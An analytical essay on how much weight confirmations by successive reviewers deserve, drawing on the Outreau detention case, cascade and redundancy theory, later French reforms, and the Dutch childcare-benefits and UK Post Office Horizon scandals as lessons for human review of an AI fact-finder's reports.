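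## How much a confirmation is worth as evidence

Fabrice Burgaud and Maurice Marlière both took comfort from the appeal chamber's agreement with them. Whether they should have done so depends on what the chamber would have decided if they had been wrong. If it would probably have agreed anyway, its agreement was worth very little. We can express this as a ratio:

**value of a confirmation = chance that the reviewer confirms a wrong finding ÷ chance that the reviewer confirms a right finding**

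A confirmation is stronger evidence when the reviewer confirms a smaller share of wrong findings relative to the share of right ones. If a reviewer confirms every right finding and 10% of wrong ones, the ratio of wrong to right is 0.1. Multiplying the odds that a finding is wrong by this ratio gives the odds after a confirmation. Someone who thought a finding had a 50% chance of being wrong, or odds of 1 to 1, should now put the odds at 0.1 to 1, which is a chance of about 9%. If a reviewer confirms 95% of right findings and 90% of wrong ones, the ratio is about 0.95, and a confirmation lowers the chance of error only from 50% to 49%.

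We can roughly estimate the ratio for the Outreau suspects because we now know who was guilty. The detention judges jailed all four of the guilty and twelve of the thirteen who were later acquitted, which gives a ratio of about 0.92. They also granted every request to extend a detention, so the ratio for extensions was 1, which means an extension was no evidence of guilt.

Judging the detention judges by this ratio is a little unfair, because they were not deciding guilt and could lawfully jail an innocent person if there was a real risk of pressure on witnesses. Seventeen suspects in one notorious case also can't represent French detention review in general. But when Burgaud said that no reviewer had told him he was on the wrong track, he was treating their decisions as support for the accusations, and this is the right ratio for measuring how much support they gave.

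The ratio can even rise above 1. Suppose half of guilty suspects confess and no innocent ones do, and judges free half of those who confess but only a tenth of those who deny. They would keep 90% of the innocent in prison and 70% of the guilty, so continued detention would be slight evidence of innocence. These numbers are invented, but the Outreau judges' habit of treating denial as a ground for detention did raise the ratio. It probably did not raise it above 1, since Badaoui confessed and stayed in prison, while several people who denied everything were released.

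### Two reviewers with the same confirmation rate

French detention judges granted about 90% of detention requests between 2001 and 2004. Jocelyne Rubantel attributed this partly to prosecutors and investigating judges having already filtered the cases. She may have been right, but the rate alone doesn't establish that.

Here is an example, again with invented numbers. Two reviewers each receive 100 requests, of which 10 are unjustified. Reviewer A reads the files and catches half of the unjustified requests, but also wrongly refuses 5% of the others. Reviewer B reads nothing and refuses 9.5% of the requests at random. On average, this is what happens:

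| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified requests refused, out of 10 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Justified requests refused, out of 90 | 4.5 | 8.55 |
| Confirmation rate | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Share of confirmed requests that are unjustified | 5.5% | 10% |
| Value of a confirmation (lower is better) | 0.53 | 1 |

Reviewer A has nearly halved the share of unjustified requests, and Reviewer B has achieved nothing beyond freeing a few people at random, yet their confirmation rates are identical. So the appeal chamber's 60 confirmations in 67 rulings do not prove that it reviewed badly. The rulings and the file contain better evidence that it did.

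We can't tell the two reviewers apart without knowing how many of their decisions were wrong, and the justice ministry could not supply that number. In investigations that ended in 2004, judges had ordered 20,513 detentions, and 599 detained people (about 3%) had their cases dismissed before trial. But the ministry did not know how many detained people the courts had acquitted. Jean-Marie Delarue, who chaired the commission that monitored pre-trial detention, told the Assemblée nationale that the court administration counted about 300 people freed on acquittal and the prison service nearly 400. Both counts left out anyone released before trial, so they would have missed both Godards and both Marécaux.

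Even a complete count would not be enough to work out the ratio, because an acquittal does not prove that a detention was unjustified, and because the ratio also depends on the people whom the judges refused to jail (2,742 in 2004). Those refusals were mistakes if most of these people were guilty and likely to put pressure on witnesses, but the judges were doing their job well if most were innocent.

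### Several reviewers and one file

Reviewers' weakness might not matter much if there were enough of them. Suppose each reviewer confirms every right finding but misses a wrong one 80% of the time. If their misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance of another's, three reviewers will all miss the error 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and ten will all miss it only 11% of the time.

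Now suppose that they all read the same file, and that in 70% of wrong cases the file hides the error from everyone. In the remaining 30%, each reviewer separately misses it a third of the time. Each still misses 80% of errors overall, but adding reviewers hardly helps. The last two columns assume that 10% of findings were wrong before any review:

| Reviewers, all of whom confirm | All miss a wrong finding (independent) | All miss a wrong finding (shared file) | Finding is still wrong (independent) | Finding is still wrong (shared file) |
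|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 51% | 71% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 11% | 70% | 1.2% | 7.2% |

These figures are also invented. With a shared file, the fourth through tenth reviewers add almost nothing, however conscientious they are. Checking the reviewers one at a time would not reveal this, because each has the same error rate whether or not they share a file.

Éric Dupond-Moretti told the commission that sixty magistrates had seen the Outreau file and none had raised the alarm. If each had missed the problem independently 80% of the time, the chance of all sixty missing it would be less than one in half a million. With the shared file, it would still be 70%. So their silence probably had a common cause. (His count is a lawyer's round figure, though, and many of the sixty would have ruled only on one person's detention.)

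Gaps in Burgaud's records cannot have been the only common cause of the reviewers' errors, because many of the contradictions were there for anyone to read. Reviewers can also share a belief that stops them from looking. Marlière believed that he could not discuss the facts with a suspect, and Lesigne agreed, telling the commission that it would have been a fault to raise them. When the commission asked Marlière which article of law said so, he conceded that his interpretation might have been too narrow. Elsewhere in France, some detention judges set out the evidence in their orders, and a few made detention conditional on further investigation. Such a judge might have caught errors that everyone at Boulogne missed.

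Reviewers are also more independent when they have their own source of information. Lesigne had the right to attend Burgaud's interviews and confrontations, but he told the commission he had not used it. The detention judges had no such right, and they could not summon the prisoner when they ruled on a release request. Rubantel said she first saw the defendants on television, during the Saint-Omer trial.

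We cannot replace the invented 70% with a real figure, because we would need to know what each magistrate had read and what a careful reader could have found in it at the time.

### Judges who follow earlier decisions

Reviewers can also all make the same mistake when the file is not misleading. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, describes how this can happen to a series of sensible people. An informational cascade begins when someone who has seen what others decided does best to follow them, whatever his own information suggests.

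Suppose that several judges rule on a detention one after another. Each forms a view that is right 70% of the time, and each knows what the earlier judges decided but not what they privately thought:

1. Judge 1 thinks the suspect should be in prison and orders detention.
2. Judge 2 reads the file, agrees and confirms.
3. Judge 3 thinks the suspect should go free. But two colleagues seem to disagree, and he has no reason to trust himself more than them, so he confirms.
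4. Judge 4 sees three decisions for detention. But Judge 3 would have confirmed whatever he thought, so Judge 4 still has only two real opinions to go on, and he confirms for the same reason.

Everyone after Judge 2 will confirm, so each further confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it adds no evidence. Judges 1 and 2 will both be wrong 9% of the time, and when they are, the hundredth judge will be wrong too. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of this research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, calls the result a "complete blockage of learning".

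None of these judges is lazy. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) likewise argues that it is rational to look at earlier decisions, because the people who made them may have known something important, but that the group does worse as a result. Houillon blamed intellectual comfort and lack of time, but if the theory is right, diligent judges with plenty of time could also follow one another.

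Sylvie Karas, a member of the appeal chamber, asked the commission why she should go further if she had read a colleague's decision, checked the parts of the file it cited and agreed with the analysis. This is better than following blindly, but the colleague had chosen what she checked, and a decision to detain someone is unlikely to cite the best evidence in his favour. Karas's colleague Aude Lefebvre said that the chamber had never treated its previous decision as settled, except when the file was at the same stage, and that even then the judges discussed it again. The exception is important because the file hardly changed after September 2002.

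The theory fits less well in another respect, its claim that mass behaviour is fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that a cascade rests on the information of the first few people, so a modest piece of public news can reverse it. Christian Godard's release after a detailed defence brief looks like such a reversal. But the Belgian police document of March 2002, which cast doubt on the main adult witness, should have had a much larger effect, and it had almost none. The judges were probably more convinced by the accusations than people in a pure cascade would be. Because their deliberations were secret, we cannot know whether any of them had doubts and put them aside.

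In the economists' model, nobody tells Judge 1 that he was right. In Outreau, Burgaud learned of each confirmation while he was still investigating, and this may have made him more confident, as Frank Berton suspected. But the chamber's agreement was only a second opinion on evidence he already had. If he took it as proof that he was right, he was counting the same statements twice. He could then question the next suspect with more confidence, and the chamber would later receive a file that appeared to describe a larger ring.

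### Agreement that is too complete

Unanimous support can be a reason for doubt. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this for police line-ups, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from a row of people. In the experiments it used, witnesses picked out a guilty person 52% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses still chose somebody, so an innocent suspect in a row of six had about a 13% chance of being chosen.

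They then assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that 90% of witnesses at a biased line-up choose the suspect whether or not he is guilty. On these figures, if half of all suspects are guilty, the chance of guilt rises to about 94% when three witnesses all choose the same man, then falls to about 59% when ten do. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would very rarely all agree, so when they do, a biased line-up becomes a likely explanation.

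Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes independent votes, whereas real judges talk to one another. They also chose the rate of bias themselves and treated each line-up as either fair or badly biased, so the exact percentages matter less than the rise and fall.

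Unanimity is a warning sign only where honest people would normally disagree. Careful judges who confirm 95% of justified requests would confirm ten such requests in a row about 60% of the time, so ten confirmations hardly distinguish them from judges who approve everything. The Outreau reviewers' unanimity was therefore only a weak warning, at least until they had made a great many decisions.

Agreement among the accusers should have caused more concern. Burgaud's group confrontations introduced the kind of bias that Gunn and colleagues describe. The first photograph albums were worse than an ordinary biased line-up because they contained only suspects, so any wrong guess implicated a suspect. In a fair line-up of six, a witness who guesses will usually pick somebody the police do not suspect, and the mistake does no harm.

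### Extra layers that make people less careful

So far, an extra reviewer has been useless at worst. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra protection can do actual harm. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards on nuclear sites, and Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, set out why this might make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons:

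- **Common-mode error:** one fault defeats several layers at once, as a misleading file can.
- **Social shirking:** people do less because they expect others to do the job.
- **Overcompensation:** people take more risks because they feel protected.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, added guards to a simulation of a simple security system and found support for two of the three. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security. But Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought the problem arose in almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. It arises because guards, unlike spare machine parts, affect how well the others work.

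Guy Canivet, then the head of the Cour de cassation, described something very like social shirking among judges. He told the commission that each magistrate involved in a detention relies on the others, and in the end nobody is responsible for the decision. Gilles Straehli, who presided over the appeal chamber at Nancy, said that his chamber had never understood parliament to want it to contradict the lower judges systematically. That is a fair reading of the law, but it means that a detention judge who expects the chamber to catch his mistakes is expecting too much.

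Canivet's account does not show that any of these magistrates would have worked harder alone. The 2001 reform offers a rough test, because an unsure investigating judge may be more willing to ask for a detention than to order one himself. According to the Assemblée nationale, detentions as a share of people under investigation fell from 37.9% in 2000 to 32.6% in 2001, but had risen to 40.9% by 2004, higher than before the reform.

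This pattern is consistent with overcompensation, but there are other explanations. The ministry counted investigations by the year in which they ended, so many of the detentions in the 2001 figure must date from before the reform. In September 2002, parliament also gave prosecutors a quick way to keep a suspect in prison while they appealed against his release. The figures therefore do not establish that investigating judges became less careful because a second judge would check their requests. They show only that adding the second judge did not bring a lasting fall in detention.

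## Changes to French detention review since Outreau and their results

Both official inquiries concluded that appeal chambers had too little real control over investigations. Parliament responded with the law of 5 March 2007, which mainly gave the chambers new powers. In 2016 it also changed the detention judge's status.

### A hearing on the whole case

An ordinary detention appeal concerned one prisoner and one decision. By law, the chamber was supposed to consider only the grounds for detention, not the strength of the accusations. In the 2005 Ministère de la Justice report, Viout's working group proposed an additional hearing at which the chamber would examine the whole investigation. This hearing would have taken place automatically after every six months of detention until the investigation closed. The chamber would therefore have heard even a case like that of Franck Lavier, who never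 appealed.

Parliament created the hearing in article 221-3 of the code of criminal procedure but made it optional. The Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire de la DACG n° 2007-09 du 25 mai 2007* (2007) explains how it works:

1. After three months in detention, a prisoner can ask the chamber's president for a hearing. The prosecution can ask too, and the president can order one himself.
2. The president decides alone, within eight days. Nobody can appeal if he refuses.
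3. If he agrees, the chamber summons the lawyers of everybody involved in the case. The president must give reasons if he refuses to let a prisoner attend.
4. The chamber has three months to rule. If it misses the deadline, every suspect who was in prison when the president ordered the hearing goes free.
5. Six months after the ruling becomes final, the president can order another hearing if someone is still in detention.

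At the hearing, a suspect can again ask for investigative steps that the president had blocked. The chamber can release people who have not asked to be released, order the investigating judge to take particular steps by a deadline, and appoint a second judge or replace the first. It can also drop the case against some suspects. Some of these powers already existed, but the chamber now had months instead of days to use them.

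The ministry expected the hearing to be especially useful when there was no direct evidence and the suspects denied the accusations, as in Outreau. It advised that a prisoner's denial could be enough to justify the request, although five years earlier judges had cited denial as a reason to keep people in prison.

A hearing of this kind in the spring of 2002 might have changed the Outreau case. The file already contained the Belgian police document about the invented murder, and the chamber could have appointed a second investigating judge whether or not Burgaud wanted one. But Beauvais would first have had to agree to the hearing, and he often kept defence appeals from his colleagues.

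The hearing is also unavailable once the investigating judge gives notice that the investigation is complete, so the Outreau prisoners could not have asked for it during most of their long wait for trial after Burgaud's notice.

Before the law passed, the deputy Alain Marsaud proposed in *Amendement n° 175* (2006) that, instead of leaving the hearing optional, the law should require the president to refer the case to the chamber whenever the prosecution or a party asked. In its circular, the ministry defends the president's discretion, arguing that prisoners can already request release or further investigation and that he needs to stop requests meant to cause delay from overloading the chamber. Dominique Wiel's 129 release requests show that the second concern had some basis. However, the six-month interval would have limited compulsory hearings to fewer than two a year in each case, so Marsaud's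 version was probably manageable.

It is unclear how often presidents have ordered the hearing. The Inspection générale de la justice, the justice ministry's inspectorate, made eighteen recommendations in *Structure et durées de la détention provisoire* (2024), and none mentions the hearing. This is only weak evidence that the hearing has not become an important safeguard, because the inspectors were mainly looking for ways to reduce prison overcrowding.

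### More judges for the appeal chambers

Viout's group had warned that most chambers could not take on such hearings without more staff. The ministry created five posts for appeal chamber judges in 2005, 46 in 2006 and 42 in 2007. But the 2007 law also let lawyers argue their case in full instead of making only "summary observations", so the new judges had to handle longer ordinary hearings as well as the existing backlog.

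In *La détention provisoire* (2007), Magalie Nord-Wagner, a law lecturer in Strasbourg, called the law's changes to detention "more symbolic than real". She thought it paradoxical to help overloaded chambers by creating another procedure for them, and said the new hearing would need adequate resources to have any effect.

By 2024, the chambers were overloaded, according to the Inspection générale de la justice. Investigating judges now mainly handled organised crime cases, which involved long inquiries abroad, many suspects and frequent appeals. The inspectors saw few remedies other than more resources and asked the ministry to pay particular attention to chambers that requested more staff. The posts added earlier may well have helped for some years, but they did not permanently solve the shortage of time that had limited the Douai judges.

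### Public hearings, lawyers and written reasons

During the Outreau investigation, no defence lawyer asked the appeal chamber for a public hearing. Lawyers no longer have to ask, because since 2007 hearings on an adult's detention have been public by default, before both the detention judge and the chamber. The prosecution, the suspect or a civil party (a victim who has joined the case) can object on certain grounds.

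Opening hearings to the public would have made little difference in Outreau if the children's representatives had preferred privacy. In rape cases, the chamber must close the hearing if a civil party entitled to a closed trial requests it. The Ministère de la Justice also told prosecutors that they should normally object to public hearings in organised crime cases. These cases now make up most of the investigating judges' work, so the exceptions probably cover a large share of the hearings that the law was meant to open.

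The 2007 law also required a lawyer at the hearing where the detention judge decides whether to jail a suspect. This was an improvement for people who had nobody to speak for them. But Nord-Wagner pointed out that a duty lawyer called to an urgent hearing would know only part of the file. Thierry Dausque and Franck Lavier also needed someone to keep challenging their detention in the months that followed, which a lawyer at the original hearing would not necessarily have done.

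Parliament also rewrote article 144. The judge must now use precise and detailed facts from the case to show that judicial supervision would not be enough. Public order is no longer a ground for detention in less serious cases, but judges can still use it for the most serious crimes, including those alleged in Outreau. They can also still detain a suspect to prevent pressure on witnesses, and the new list of grounds does not stop them from inferring that risk from the suspect's denial.

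As Nord-Wagner noted, the old law had also required reasons, and judges had often met this requirement with one stock sentence that supervision was insufficient. She thought the new wording would matter only if judges changed their habits and higher courts checked the reasons closely.

The Cour de cassation did become stricter about the reasons judges must give for authorising house searches. In 2013 it still allowed a detention judge to rely on the reasons in the prosecutor's request by referring to it. In November 2016 it began to require reasons specific to the case. These rulings concerned only searches that police carried out without the occupant's consent, but a similar rule for detention orders would have made it harder for several magistrates in the Outreau case to sign the same text.

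### Three investigating judges instead of one

A more ambitious reform would have changed the investigation itself by replacing the single investigating judge with a panel of three. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi tendant à renforcer l'équilibre de la procédure pénale* (2007), which deputies adopted on 22 February that year, began with this plan. A colleague with equal powers could have objected to Burgaud's group confrontations while there was still time to hold separate ones.

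The panels needed many more investigating judges, and preparation was already a concern while the bill was in parliament. A Sénat report lists a new article requiring the government to report on its preparations for the panels. Parliament postponed the reform several times and repealed it in 2016, before any panel had sat.

A weaker version survived in the investigation hubs (*pôles de l'instruction*), which bring several investigating judges together to handle serious crimes and complicated cases. The government told the Assemblée nationale that the hubs would make it easier to assign more than one judge to a case, because the appeal chamber's president could order this on his own initiative or at a party's request. Beauvais had only been able to suggest it. But the president still has to recognise that a case needs a second judge, and one judge still handles many cases alone.

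The deputy André Chassaigne complained that the government had prepared the law without consulting the magistrates' unions. In *Question écrite n° 122544*, he wrote that the law was "supposed" to answer the problems Outreau had raised.

### The detention judge's status and workload

When Viout's group studied the post of detention judge, few judges wanted it. It often went to a judge new to the court, sometimes with a promise of a quick move to another job. Many courts rotated the post among several judges, which the group considered harmful because no one followed a case from start to finish. The group thought a panel of detention judges would be almost impossible to organise, and recommended permanent, trained detention judges instead.

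Until 2016, the president of the court chose the detention judge from among its judges. Parliament then made the role a specialised post filled by presidential decree, so the court's president could no longer give the job to someone else. This made detention judges more independent and helped them build up experience. But inexperience was not the main problem at Boulogne, since Marlière was a former investigating judge.

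Parliament has also kept adding to detention judges' duties. Frédéric Nguyen, a senior detention judge in Paris, describes the result as an "institution in crisis" in *Le juge des libertés et de la détention et ses nouvelles attributions* (2023), an issue of the national judicial school's journal, Revue Justice Actualités. Detention judges had acquired responsibility for phone taps, immigration detention, psychiatric patients in isolation or restraints, and quarantine during the pandemic. In 2020, one group of Paris hospitals alone isolated patients for more than 48 hours on 2,400 occasions.

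Immigration cases also take a great deal of time. The Ministère de la Justice's *La protection des libertés* (2025) counts 46,500 requests in 2024 concerning foreigners held in detention centres or at the border. With so many other urgent decisions to make, even a specialist judge will find it harder to read a long criminal file carefully.

Nguyen also argues that a detention judge still has no power to investigate or to question the investigating judge's decision to name someone as a suspect. Marlière described his role in Outreau in much the same way. The Cour de cassation widened the detention judge's role slightly in June 2022, when it ruled that a judge deciding whether to detain an extradited person must, if that person raises the point, check what the other country agreed to when it handed them over. Nguyen objects that this goes beyond the detention judge's powers. If he is right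 about the law, a detention judge who doubts the evidence can still do little except refuse the detention.

Jean-Baptiste Thierry, a law lecturer writing in the same issue, is more optimistic. He argues that European and constitutional rulings have forced parliament and the courts to make the detention judge more than a puppet, and he hopes the role can now become stable. His argument is strongest on prison conditions. Since 2020, French courts have had to provide an effective remedy for prisoners held in degrading conditions, and parliament later made the detention judge responsible for such complaints from people awaiting trial. But this does not help the judge decide whether an accusation is believable.

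Detention judges gained more time to check practical alternatives to prison. They could already postpone a hearing if the suspect asked for time to prepare, but suspects rarely asked, because they usually had to wait in prison. In 2003, only 568 of 24,001 detention orders followed a postponed hearing, according to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale. Viout's group proposed letting judges postpone hearings on their own initiative while someone verified, for instance, that the suspect had somewhere to live. The 2007 law allowed this for up to four working days.

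A more recent provision, listed by the Assemblée nationale, lets the judge jail a suspect for up to fifteen days while the probation service checks whether electronic house arrest is feasible. Such a check could have settled the appeal chamber's question about Roselyne Godard's address much sooner. But these checks help only if judges then use alternatives to detention, and on 1 January 2023 just 543 people in France were under electronic house arrest before trial.

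### Detention figures since the reforms

The confirmation rate would be a useful, if imperfect, test of whether detention judges have become more demanding. They granted about 90% of requests between 2001 and 2004, but a reliable recent figure is hard to obtain. The Inspection générale de la justice found in 2024 that the justice system's statistical software had no section for detention and the other measures judges can impose before trial. It recommended creating one. Other figures give a rough idea of what has happened:

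| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prisoners without a final conviction | 21.3% (January 2014) | 25.2% (January 2024) |
| Share of suspects in detention when an investigating judge sent them for trial | 21% (2022) | 18% (2023) |
| The same share in the most serious cases | 50% (2022) | About 33% (2023) |
| Compensation for the detention of people later cleared | €11.2 million (2022) | €13.5 million (2024) |

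On 1 March 2024, French prisons held 23,683 people without a final conviction. Their share of the prison population has risen, but this is weak evidence about the people who review investigations, because about half of those who enter pre-trial detention now do so through a fast-track trial procedure that involves no investigating judge. The average length of pre-trial detention also rose by 35% between 2014 and 2022 as investigations took longer, so the reforms did not prevent long detentions.

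The share of suspects in detention at the end of an investigation is closer to what the reforms were meant to change. In the most serious cases, it fell from a half to a third in one year, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Le juge d'instruction* (2023) and *Le juge d'instruction* (2024). The fall is so large that it may reflect a change in how the ministry counted. Two years of figures are also too few to attribute the fall to a law from 2007.

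Compensation claims give a rough idea of how many people French courts detain and later clear. People who had been detained and cleared made 547 claims in 2022, slightly above the yearly average of 513 for 2012 to 2022. The total paid reached a record €14.9 million in 2023, then fell by 9.4% in 2024, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Infos rapides justice* (2025). Not everyone who is cleared makes a claim, but these figures show no clear fall in that number.

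Strict time limits can free people whom every reviewer would have kept in prison. The Inspection générale de la justice's *L'organisation de la chaîne pénale en matière criminelle* (2024) began after several people accused of serious crimes went free because the courts failed to extend their detention in time. Such limits protect innocent prisoners from endless renewals, but they apply equally to guilty and dangerous ones.

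The inspectors who studied detention that year suggested less drastic changes for the most serious cases. They asked the ministry to consider requiring judges to renew detention more often, as they already must for lesser offences, and to give reasons if they keep a suspect in prison when sending him for trial. In Outreau, the second change would have required Cyril Lacombe to justify each detention again in March 2003, including those of men who never asked for release.

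## What happens when people review a machine's findings

In the Outreau case, a human investigator gathered the evidence and wrote the first account of it. An agency could instead give this work to an AI fact-finder, a system that reads the case records, selects the relevant ones and writes an account of what happened. People would then decide whether to accept the account, much as the judges at Boulogne and Douai reviewed Burgaud's file.

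Suppose a benefits office uses such a system to look for people who were overpaid housing support. One woman's records run to 900 pages of bank statements, letters and notes of phone calls. The system picks out 40 pages and writes a three-page account, according to which her partner lived with her for two years and she owes €14,000. An official approves the account. The woman appeals, and an appeal body receives the account, the 40 pages and her letter of objection.

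If the account misquotes a bank statement, either reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the account with the 40 pages. But suppose the other 860 pages include a landlord's letter showing that the partner rented a room across town. Every sentence in the account may then match its source while the conclusion is wrong. A reviewer would find the letter only if they searched the whole file or the woman mentioned it.

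These reviewers would have one advantage over the Outreau judges. Nobody could check Burgaud's interview records against an original, but a reviewer with enough time could read what the bank and the landlord wrote. But the office would use the same system for everybody, so a flaw in how the system selects pages could harm thousands of people, whereas Burgaud's methods harmed the people in his own cases.

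Two public scandals show how several layers of human reviewers dealt with automated systems, though neither involved a modern AI model. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used risk profiles and automated decisions to recover childcare benefits. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted people based on figures from an accounting program.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays working parents part of the cost of childcare. It paid the money in advance, and the benefits branch of the tax authority began only after 2009 to check systematically whether parents had been entitled to it. If parents could not prove that they had paid all their childcare costs for a year, including their own share, the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

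A parent could object to the authority itself, then appeal to a district court, and finally to the Council of State (Raad van State), whose judicial division is the country's highest general administrative court. The division accepted this "all-or-nothing" rule from 2011 until October 2019. In the Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a review of its own conduct, the division concluded that it had kept the rule for too long and apologised. Although the division was investigating itself, with an outside committee observing, its account is not flattering.

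The division had many chances to change course. It received 1,875 appeals about the benefit between 2008 and 2020 and ruled on 1,591 of them. About 1,000 of these rulings concerned decisions that had cut a family's benefit to zero. More than sixty judges took part, which is close to the number of magistrates Éric Dupond-Moretti counted in the Outreau case.

The all-or-nothing rule looked sensible in the early cases because many parents had no proof of payment at all, and some childcare agencies had committed fraud. In one case, the parents could account for only €1,600 out of €60,000. The law did not specify what should happen when parents could prove only part of their costs, so the division had to interpret it, and it accepted the authority's strict reading. Over the following years the gaps in parents' records shrank, but the rule stayed the same. One family received €15,937 for 2014 and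 could not account for €2,174 of it, and under the rule they would have owed the full amount.

The judges could see the decision in front of them, the file that the authority had supplied and whatever the parents had sent in. They could not see much of what surrounded the decision:

- **How the authority chose whom to investigate.** It had used risk profiles and methods that drew on people's nationality, and had kept a blacklist. None of this came to light in the appeals, and no parent complained of it there.
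- **How it collected the debts.** Parliament had given disputes about collection to a different set of courts.
- **The rest of the family's dealings with the authority.** Parents received separate decisions for each year, and for the benefit and its recovery, and had to challenge each one.
- **Possibly, some of the parents' own evidence.** Parents and lawyers said that documents they had sent to the authority were missing from the court file.

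The judges asked about the consequences for families. The authority's representatives regularly answered that parents could have a payment plan unless they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and that after 24 monthly instalments, based on what the family could afford, the authority would not collect the rest. According to the Raad van State, this persuaded the judges that the burden was manageable. But the authority left out certain debts when calculating what a family could afford, so some parents on a plan still faced forced collection.

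A judge could have asked for evidence of how the plans worked in practice, since Dutch administrative judges are allowed to investigate facts themselves. But each judge was dealing with one family, and the answer sounded reasonable.

The hidden risk profiles matter more for an AI fact-finder, because reviewers who see only the cases a system has selected cannot judge how it selects them. A judge could examine a family's papers, find a real gap in them and still have no way of noticing that the authority had searched some nationalities more thoroughly than others. To see the unfairness, the judge would have had to compare the families the authority investigated with those it left alone, and no appeal contained that comparison.

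The affair is much weaker evidence that judges trust computers too readily. The judges were mainly accepting a human reading of the law, which other judges rejected. *Mens of computer* (Bolhuis, 2021) notes that most administrative judges saw little room to be less strict, even when they thought the result was out of proportion. A small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the rule.

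The Rotterdam court also wrote to the division to explain its reasoning. Judges from both levels discussed the letter in February 2014, but the division never answered it or addressed its arguments in rulings. Some of the division's members later recalled that colleagues cared so much about treating every case alike that it was hard to express unease about a particular result. The division describes itself as caught in a legal "fish trap" (*fuik*) of its own making. From 2015 it also helped settle about a hundred cases, which benefited those parents but probably delayed a general solution.

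So an independent second opinion existed for more than five years and changed nothing, much like the Belgian police document in Outreau.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 2000, the Post Office introduced an accounting program called Horizon in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches and often owned the shop around them, had to use it. Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the sub-postmaster had to make up the difference.

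The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes how the Post Office itself prosecuted 42 sub-postmasters and other branch staff, who were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting in England and Wales between 2003 and 2013. Sub-postmasters could not dispute a figure within Horizon, the branch accounting system, and had to telephone a helpline instead. The Post Office then treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt. Some people paid it with their own or borrowed money. Others could not pay and signed false accounts to hide a loss they did not believe was real, so a figure that may have been wrong led them to commit an offence.

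The courts saw a shortfall and a defendant who could not explain it, but they did not see the records that might have explained it. Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, kept files on individual faults and a general log of known errors, and the Post Office had a contractual right to both. The Court of Appeal knew of no case among the 42 prosecutions in which the Post Office had disclosed any of these documents. Fujitsu could also alter a branch's data without the sub-postmaster knowing, which emerged only in later civil litigation.

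Some defendants had asked for different records, the audit data, which logged every key that branch staff pressed. This data would have helped a reviewer check whether someone had typed a wrong amount. It would have been less useful for showing that the program had a known fault, because that information was in Fujitsu's error files. Access to source material therefore helps a reviewer only if it includes the records that could expose the particular mistake.

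Each court also dealt with one branch at a time. An unexplained loss at a single branch looks like theft or carelessness, but the same kind of loss at many branches suggests a fault in the program. Fujitsu's files could show this pattern. One from April 2001 concerned "phantom sales" at several branches and recorded that more than one sub-postmaster was unhappy about the failure to investigate.

In August 2010 a Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending the Horizon program. He treated successful prosecutions as evidence that the sub-postmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound. But the courts had assumed Horizon was reliable when they convicted people, so their verdicts could not be evidence that it was. Burgaud made the same mistake when he took comfort from the appeal chamber.

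In his report, Ismay also advised against relying on an independent review. He warned that any investigation would have to be disclosed in court, and that if the Post Office appeared to doubt its own system, it would have to stop all the prosecutions. The Post Office did not appoint outside investigators until July 2012. They concluded that Horizon could, in some circumstances, be systemically flawed from a user's point of view.

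The Solicitors Journal's *Going postal* points out that many defendants had pleaded guilty, presumably often on legal advice. In those cases no jury tested Horizon's figures. Each guilty plea then went on the record as further confirmation of the figures, although it may have shown only that the defendant saw no way to dispute them.

The Court of Appeal had better information than the trial courts because a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, had by then examined Horizon at length in a civil case brought by about 580 sub-postmasters. The appeal court accepted his finding that the program was not reliable enough to justify the Post Office's confidence in it. As Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) explains, the court quashed 39 of the 42 convictions because a fair trial had been impossible and because it was an affront to the public conscience to prosecute these people at all.

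Years of criminal trials had not produced the documents, and it took a mass civil action to obtain them. Even then, appeals corrected only a small part of the damage. Parliament passed a special act in 2024, and the Ministry of Justice has since quashed 611 convictions under it, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

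The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, the report estimated that about 1,000 people had been prosecuted and convicted. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some senior people at the Post Office had known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The volume covered the harm to the victims and their compensation, and left blame for later.

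A judge who doubted Horizon's records would still have needed some evidence of a fault, and the prosecutor controlled that evidence. Horizon is often described as a story about misplaced trust in computers, and Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office* draws the lesson that nobody should ever assume computerised records are accurate. This is good advice, but the sub-postmasters were already highly sceptical. The Post Office required them to prove that the loss was not their responsibility, and few people could do that without Fujitsu's files.

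### Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

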